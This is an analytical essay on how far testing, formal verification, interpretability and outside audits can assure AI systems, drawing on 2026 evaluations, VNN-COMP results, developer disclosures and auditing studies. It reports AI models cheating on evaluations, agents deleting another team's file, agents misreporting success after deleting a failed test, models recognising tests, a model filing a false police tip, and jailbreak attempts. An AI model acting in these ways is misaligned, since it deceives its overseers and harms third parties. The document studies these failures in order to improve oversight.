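The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 9.1 to 14.1 percent for four of the models, each over 475 runs. AISI says a model can appear to have an ability when it has only exploited a weakness in the test. A certifier who counted those passes as successes would not be measuring the ability the test was meant to measure.

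The last assumption causes the most trouble for general-purpose models. Littlewood's advice to restart the count from zero after a repair also applies to retraining. The company Gray Swan lists safety results for five new models from two developers between 10 and 18 November 2026. A developer who updates a model every few months has to repeat the tests each time or explain why the old results still apply.

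### What testing does reveal

Testing is much better at finding common faults than at ruling out rare ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without filing a report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

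The cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences that large matter to anyone choosing a model, but a buyer probably could not have predicted them from training records. Knowing the developer helps somewhat, since OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. But Google also made Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in only 8.0 percent of runs.

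The same results are much too imprecise to support a strict safety claim. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, and Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. If that is a 95 percent interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. A model that never cheated in 140 runs could still have a true rate of about 2 percent. The average also depends on which 25 scenarios the researchers wrote, so it doesn't predict how often an agent will cheat in a particular company. A good result on one test may not carry over to another. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

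Testers can often run enough trials on a language model. A Gray Swan contest in November 2026 drew 5.7 million attempts to break models' safeguards in twelve days, and about 2.8 percent succeeded. But unlike the weather that a runway detector faces, people who want something from a language model will keep trying until a safeguard fails. On Gray Swan's test of safeguards against helping with chemical weapons, a single attack on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4 percent of the time. If repeated attacks were independent, 50 of them would have about an even chance of at least one success.

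### Tests that the model recognises

A large language model, unlike a runway detector, might behave better because it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by asking models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92 on the AUROC scale, where guessing gives 0.5.

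If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the trials no longer resemble real use, and running more of the same tests won't fix this. The 3/n rule would then bound only how often the model fails when it detects a test.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by studying real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which AI agents helped people write software. In around 2 percent of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert. Such figures are more relevant to a buyer than results from artificial scenarios, but they become available after people have already relied on the model, which is too late for them to be the main evidence for a function that could kill someone.

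### What a neural-network verifier proves

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. The single neuron that could replace the cargo fire software opens the valve if

(2 × armed) + (1 × smoke) + (1 × heat) > 2.5

Suppose the inputs can now take any value from 0 to 1, and the engineers want to verify that the valve stays shut when neither detector reads above 0.2. The largest possible sum is 2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.4, which is below 2.5, so this one addition is enough to verify every input in that region.

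The calculation also catches the faulty neuron with a weight of 3 for "armed", which passed the coverage tests. Its largest possible sum is 3.4, and it fails on the input "armed, no smoke, no heat". A neural-network verifier applies this kind of check to a whole network. The engineer specifies a region of inputs and a limit on the outputs, and the verifier either proves that the outputs stay within the limit for every input in the region, finds an input for which they don't, or runs out of time.

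The difficulty comes from the step in which most networks replace negative sums with zero. This step is easy to handle if a neuron's sum has the same sign throughout the region, but if the sum could be positive or negative, the verifier must account for both cases. Fifty such neurons could produce 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion. Modern verifiers avoid most of that work by calculating rough limits first and splitting the problem only where the limits are too loose. But the rough limits get looser with every layer, and a larger region leaves more neurons whose sums could have either sign. The computation required therefore depends on the size of both the region and the network.

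### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reports the latest results of an annual competition in which researchers compare their verifiers. The main part had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94 percent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

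The problems were more varied than that success rate suggests.

| Task | Weights in the network | What could vary | What the verifier had to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Five numbers describing the aircraft's situation | The advice obeys one of ten rules |
| Classifying photographs | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values | The classification stays the same |
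| Classifying small pictures with a transformer, the design behind language models | 68,000 to 76,000 | Every pixel value, by 1/255 of its range | The classification stays the same |
| Recognising objects in a room | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Camera position, by about a hundredth of a millimetre, or a tiny rotation | The classification stays the same |
| Steering an aircraft along a taxiway | 203,000 | Position, heading and two numbers that change the scene | The output stays close to that of a simpler model |

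In 2023, Durand and colleagues dismissed formal verifiers because they worked only on small, simple networks and could not handle real aerospace models. Size is a weaker objection now that a problem set includes a network with 138 million weights, but each proof still covers only a tiny region of inputs. If a proof covered camera positions within a hundredth of a millimetre either way, a straight approach from three nautical miles out would need about 278 million proofs. Each change of height, heading or lighting would need another set of proofs.

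In the taxiway problem, researchers covered more meaningful regions by attaching a second network that generates images of the taxiway. The verifier could then vary the aircraft's position and heading directly instead of hundreds of pixels. The proof holds for every image the second network can generate. It does not cover a real taxiway with a puddle if the network never generates such an image, so somebody still has to show that the generated images represent the real ones.

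Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, though this makes them somewhat less accurate. One network in the competition classified 83.5 percent of its test pictures correctly, but a verifier could confirm that the answer was both right and stable under small changes for only 66.0 percent.

Verifiers are programs too, and they have faults. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the fourth-placed program that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, but only one from the winner. The mathematics can also assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs with rounded numbers. A certifier would want evidence about both the verifier and the version of the network on the aircraft's computer, and some of that evidence would concern process.

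This kind of proof is still far out of reach for language models. The 6.9-billion-weight models that O'Brien and colleagues trained were small by current standards, but they were about 90,000 times the size of the largest transformer among the small picture classifiers. *BEAVER* (2025) and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) address this problem, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) addresses how to spread verification across many processors. AI may speed up this work. Over two months, two researchers had an AI coding agent write the program that came second in the competition, only 56 problems behind the winner.

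### Properties that nobody can write down

Even with more computing power, an engineer couldn't prove that a network detects pedestrians. The engineer would have to give the verifier a statement such as "for every picture that contains a pedestrian, the output includes a box around that pedestrian", and the verifier would need a mathematical definition of the pictures that contain pedestrians. Nobody can write that definition, for the same reason that nobody can write low-level requirements for a runway detector.

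Researchers therefore prove narrower properties. In the competition's object-detection problem, they check whether the network will still find the same object in a given picture when the pixels change slightly. A detector could pass this check on thousands of pictures and still miss a person in a wheelchair if none of them showed a wheelchair user. Neogi argues more generally that a learned component depends so heavily on its surroundings that engineers struggle to state precise, measurable criteria.

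"Is honest" is even harder to define, because a definition would have to cover what is true, what the model has grounds to believe and how a reader will understand its words. One problem in the competition shows how far verifiers are from proving honesty. It concerned people asking a chatbot whether it is human, a question EU law requires the chatbot to answer correctly. Researchers collected different ways of asking, used a language model to turn each sentence into 30 numbers, and drew a box around the resulting points. The verifier had to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box as that question.

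A successful proof helps a developer who wants to route such questions to a fixed reply. But it covers only a network of about 4,000 weights. It doesn't cover the language model that produced the 30 numbers, unusual phrasings that fall outside the box, or the chatbot's replies.

Verification is most useful where engineers can write down a rule the model must follow. For a network like Collins's, which recommends cruising altitudes from a few numerical inputs, the rule might be that it never recommends an altitude above the aircraft's limit. A verifier could check that rule over the whole range of inputs, which would be much stronger evidence than any training record. Engineers would still have to test whether the recommended altitudes are good ones.

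### Cheaper proofs for conventional software

Proof is advancing much faster for ordinary code, whether people or AI systems write it. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. For comparison, experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

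Some useful properties of ordinary code can be defined precisely, and in nearly the same way for every program. One is that the program never reads or writes memory outside the space it is allowed to use. Anthropic's examples include a proof that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such a proof doesn't show that a program does its job, but it rules out a class of dangerous faults.

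A machine-checkable proof also lets a certifier rely on a small program that checks every step, instead of having to trust the proof's author, whether a person or an AI. Much of DO-178C exists to give confidence in the people and methods behind the code. If developers can easily prove that the code meets its low-level requirements, the reviews and coverage measurements that serve the same purpose become harder to justify. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, has let developers use formal methods towards the standard's objectives since 2011.

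The rest of the standard's rationale still holds, because testing for very low failure rates is no easier than before, and a proof can't correct bad requirements such as those for MCAS. Rushby roughly estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance that a Level A program contains a dangerous fault. If nine-tenths of that chance came from bad requirements, removing every coding error would only reduce it to 0.9 in 10,000.

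Easier proof therefore weakens the case for process evidence mostly in checking code against written requirements, where that evidence already worked best. Certifiers of learned models gain much less, because those models have no detailed requirements to be proved against. They still benefit indirectly, because engineers could prove the correctness of more of the conventional software around a network, including a runtime monitor.

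### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a network do. If they fully succeeded, an inspector could read a trained model somewhat as a reviewer reads code, and the central objection to learning assurance would be much weaker.

Individual neurons in a trained model may be easier to interpret than most researchers believed, since the usual view is that they mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most neurons are understandable. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers report that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated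 concepts at once.

These findings make inspection more promising, but a list of neurons and their jobs would not be enough to certify a model. In a network with a million neurons, the remaining 10 percent would be 100,000 neurons without one clear job. A neuron with a main job may also have minor ones, which could matter in the rare situations that worry a certifier. Researchers often identify a neuron's job by looking at the inputs that activate it, so the label may be wrong for inputs they haven't tried.

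Even with perfect labels for a network's parts, an inspector can miss a fault, as in the faulty fire-valve neuron, because the inspector also has to work out how the numbers combine. A verifier can do that for small networks, but nobody has a method for large ones that derives a guarantee about the whole network from what its parts do.

Durand and colleagues decided not to examine the model's inner workings. They thought interpretation might help developers find faults but was unnecessary for certification, which should depend on performance. They even suggested that records of the training data might not be critical, provided that the developer could trace the finished model and the test data. Their own precautions show a limit to relying on performance alone. They put a separate team in charge of the test pictures so that developers could not see them, and a certifier can confirm this only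 from access records.

Their position also means giving up a useful source of tests. Suppose inspection shows that a detector trained on runways with both painted stripes and edge lights responds mainly to the lights. This doesn't prove that the detector is unsafe, since other neurons might respond to the stripes. But it gives the engineers a reason to test the detector again with the lights off.

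## Whether outsiders can confirm that an AI developer followed its process

Developers of general-purpose AI models write their own records, hold most of the evidence behind them and largely decide who may see it. Their records are therefore weaker evidence than similar documents in aviation, where a regulator reads them and can ask for more evidence or refuse approval. A test report or access log supports a safety claim only if someone who could contradict the document has checked it.

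Since 2023, standards bodies and legislators have written several sets of rules on how AI developers should manage risk. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began arranging for outside researchers to check some of the work at the companies' premises.

### What the rules require

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes a management system for AI. A company that adopts it must set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct what it finds. Adoption is voluntary, and a company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, whose auditors sample the company's documents and interview its staff. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and OpenAI names the standard as an influence on its safety framework.

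An auditor can certify a company's management system without establishing that its models are safe. Suppose a company's policy requires a vice-president to approve any model that fails more than 5 percent of its safety tests. An auditor can confirm that the policy exists, that staff ran the tests and that the vice-president signed. If the tests were too easy, or the model detected that it was being tested and behaved differently, the company can still keep its certificate. DO-178C also requires plans and signatures, but a developer can meet some of its objectives only by testing the program.

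Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires a similar system from providers of high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants. They must document their procedures for design, testing, data management and incident reporting. For most high-risk AI, the provider checks its own compliance. The duty does not cover general-purpose models as such, so it would apply to a firm that builds a hiring tool on a language model but not to the developer that trained the model.

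The draft European standard prEN 18286, which went out for public comment in October 2025, would set out how providers can satisfy Article 17. It covers a product's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does, but it is still a standard for a company's procedures.

Two other measures apply to the developers of the largest models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Developers that follow its safety chapter evaluate their models, report the results to the European Commission's AI Office and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published one framework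 to cover both sets of obligations.

| Instrument | Legal status | Who checks | Does anyone have to test the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard since December 2023 | A certification body that the company hires | The company sets its own tests, and the auditor need not repeat them |
| Article 17, EU AI Act | Law, originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring | Usually the provider itself; an outside body for some biometric systems | The provider must test the system |
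| prEN 18286 | Draft | As for Article 17 | As for Article 17 |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary. The duties behind it have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had power to enforce them since August 2026 | The AI Office, with independent evaluators in many cases | Yes, and the AI Office can also run its own evaluation |
| SB 53 | Law in force since January 2026 | California's attorney general can sue | No. Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |

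Of the five, only the European rules for general-purpose models let a public authority demand access to a model and test it. SB 53 instead prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But an official who has only the published statement has nothing to check it against unless an employee comes forward.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have added

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats a full safety case as an aspiration because new abilities emerge as models improve, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

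OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the company's current controls. A model must pass one review before staff can use it outside research and another before public release. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An outsider with permission could check the last claim by timing a halt. Checking whether a review was thorough would take much longer, and the outsider would need to see what the review committee saw.

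Such access matters because some dangers of general-purpose models arise before there is a finished product to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that testing the final version could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development. It also says many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it. A runway detector can't damage anything during training, so its process records matter only as evidence about the detector. If a model can act on other people's computers during training, the process is also a safeguard, and someone has to check that it works.

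In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started work on those terms. The six-person team uses company equipment and internal tools. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce.

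| Arrangement | What the assessor examines | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | The same, and Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees tell it |
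| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | The same, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. The company kept the right to require redactions, however, so METR's evidence is less protected than its conclusions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a finding, though not simply because the finding is unfavourable, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo can then tell readers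 how the redaction affected its conclusions.

The programme gives less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six weeks on site are not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI must approve the staff that Transluce sends and decides on each request for more information. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. That rule would discourage employees who wanted to report that a review had been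 a formality.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. The terms also include some real protections. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing and workspace, will publish a list of requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

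### METR and the August risk report

METR had a chance to publicly contradict a developer over Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The report considered, among other things, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors may produce dangerous abilities faster than anyone can prepare for them. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

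METR also saw the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, though it also described a true factor above two as plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

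The public wording was arguably accurate, but readers could not have told from it whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.3. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

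An outside check therefore corrected a published account, though twelve weeks after it appeared. The check worked because METR could compare two versions of the same document. A certification auditor who confirmed that Anthropic had published a risk report on schedule would have had no reason to compare them.

METR's own estimate is much harder for anyone else to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This figure compares two periods, whereas the August factor compares research with and without AI, so the fact that both are about two does not confirm either. METR's main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa reports that other reasonable assumptions about task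 difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The judgement of "about two" also drew on internal evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, and the redactions may even serve safety, but readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, since METR did not build the models, but it falls short of aviation, where the certifying authority can see the evidence itself.

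The terms of outside review have varied even for a single report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though the company removed nothing. They also relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could find weak reasoning more easily than omitted facts.

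### Two months to find a false tip

A reviewer can examine only what a company knows or has logged. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip ended up as spam. Anthropic described the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other actions its models had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal work. Fortune reported that month that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

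The harm was small, but the delay is evidence about the process. The police had the tip but no reason to think an AI had sent it. Anthropic could trace its model's actions but took about two months to find and report this one. During that time, an outside auditor could have found the company's monitoring and incident response procedures in good order. Exposing the weakness would have required searching the records of the models' actions, or planting a harmless violation and timing the response.

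Neither SB 53 nor the EU code would clearly have required a report, because their incident rules cover much more serious harm. Anthropic disclosed the case anyway and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A developer that never looked for such actions would have had nothing to disclose and would have seemed more careful than Anthropic.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers that automatically screen users' requests and the model's answers. Neither the company nor any outside check had found the gap earlier. Anthropic revised its past assessment of the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons, because that assessment had relied on the partly missing safeguard.

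### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on how to get outside auditors to report honestly comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year trial with 473 plants. They chose about half the plants at random for the reform, and the rest kept the old system. Under the reform, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers revisited a sample of these plants to repeat the measurements, and in the second year an auditor's pay also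 depended on accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80 percent less likely to report a violation as compliance. This difference did not come simply from hiring more honest people, because some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. Plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

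These figures allow a rough calculation of what a clean report was worth. Take 100 plants, of which 41 comply and 59 do not. If the 7 plants that auditors reported were all real violators, another 52 violators received clean reports. The chance that a plant with a clean report really complied was

41 ÷ (41 + 52) ≈ 44 percent.

Someone who hadn't seen the report would have put the chance at 41 percent, so the audit barely changed the odds, even though it produced a signed document with measurements. If the reform removed 80 percent of the false reports, about 10 would remain, and the same calculation would give 41 ÷ (41 + 10), or about 80 percent.

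The AI arrangements have only some of the features that Duflo and colleagues tested. OpenAI and Anthropic choose their assessors instead of having them assigned at random. Transluce's refusal of payment removes one source of pressure, but an assessor still needs the developer's permission to come back. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers an earlier exercise with several companies, acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with those companies affected the exercise's design. No second team repeats an assessor's work, and redactions would make that difficult.

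The comparison has limits. The auditors in Gujarat competed for cheap, routine contracts, while METR's value depends on its reputation for independence. METR also published a finding that Anthropic's report fell short. Measuring dust is simpler than judging whether a company's research has doubled in speed, so even honest evaluators may disagree. But the trial kept the legal limits the same and changed who chose and paid the auditors and whether anyone checked them. Current AI rules give much less detail on these auditing arrangements than on what developers should document.

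### Planning laws and self-reported results

Bennear's 2007 study of pollution-planning laws gives some support to Coglianese and Crum's case for management-based regulation. Bennear compared changes over time at plants in states with and without such laws, which removes the effect of fixed differences between the two groups. The laws appeared to cut toxic releases by roughly 30 percent, but the effect faded after about six years.

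The fading might mean that plants made the cheap improvements first and then ran out, or that planning turned into paperwork. The second possibility is more worrying for an AI developer, because new models can bring new hazards every few months, and a safety framework copied from the last model would not cover them.

Bennear's data also came from the plants, which report their own releases to a federal inventory. If a planning plant and its neighbour both released 100 tonnes, but the planning plant reported 70, the law would seem to have cut pollution by 30 percent without removing any. Nothing suggests that this happened on a large scale, and plants in both groups had the same duty to report. Still, the errors in Gujarat were large enough to hide or create an effect of that size. The study is good evidence that required planning can help, though nobody outside the plants measured most of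 the releases.

AI companies do not even self-report a comparable figure, such as a count of serious failures that they all report in the same way. Regulators would therefore have trouble telling whether firms with better plans had safer models.

### The case that checking will improve

Optimists can reply that these arrangements are very new, and that disclosure and auditing tend to improve with use. METR's work with Anthropic offers some support for this view. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed a pilot report on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage the company's work. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse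 questions. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR updated its review. For the August report, METR also received internal metrics and interviews, and by October its staff had desks in Anthropic's building.

Each round exposed a defect that the next could address, much as aviation's standards grew out of investigations of past failures. Assessors are also learning what to ask for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which borrows from auditing in other industries, proposes that a developer should state specific safety claims for the evaluator to try to verify or falsify. One claim Apollo is to test at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single authenticated record of an attempt would disprove this claim, whereas a certificate for a management system can rarely be refuted so definitely. An honest search of the logs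 could therefore produce a clear answer.

Some public rules may come from two California bills that OpenAI has supported, SB 813 on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own principles for assessors include time for the company to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because publishing a flaw early helps attackers. But delaying a finding that a company misdescribed its own process mostly protects the company.

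Outside checks will not necessarily improve, because a developer that grants access voluntarily can also reduce it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding on whether OpenAI's models might act against users. Aviation improved its checks over decades, helped by stable designs, long relationships and regulators with legal power. The Boeing 737 MAX showed that even those checks can weaken when a regulator delegates too much.

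For now, a certifier or customer can give substantial weight to a developer's process record where an outside team has compared it with internal evidence and published the terms of its access. Outside teams have done this for a few claims at two companies. Transluce plans to begin a broader assessment at OpenAI in early 2027 and has promised to list what it asked to see and what the company refused.
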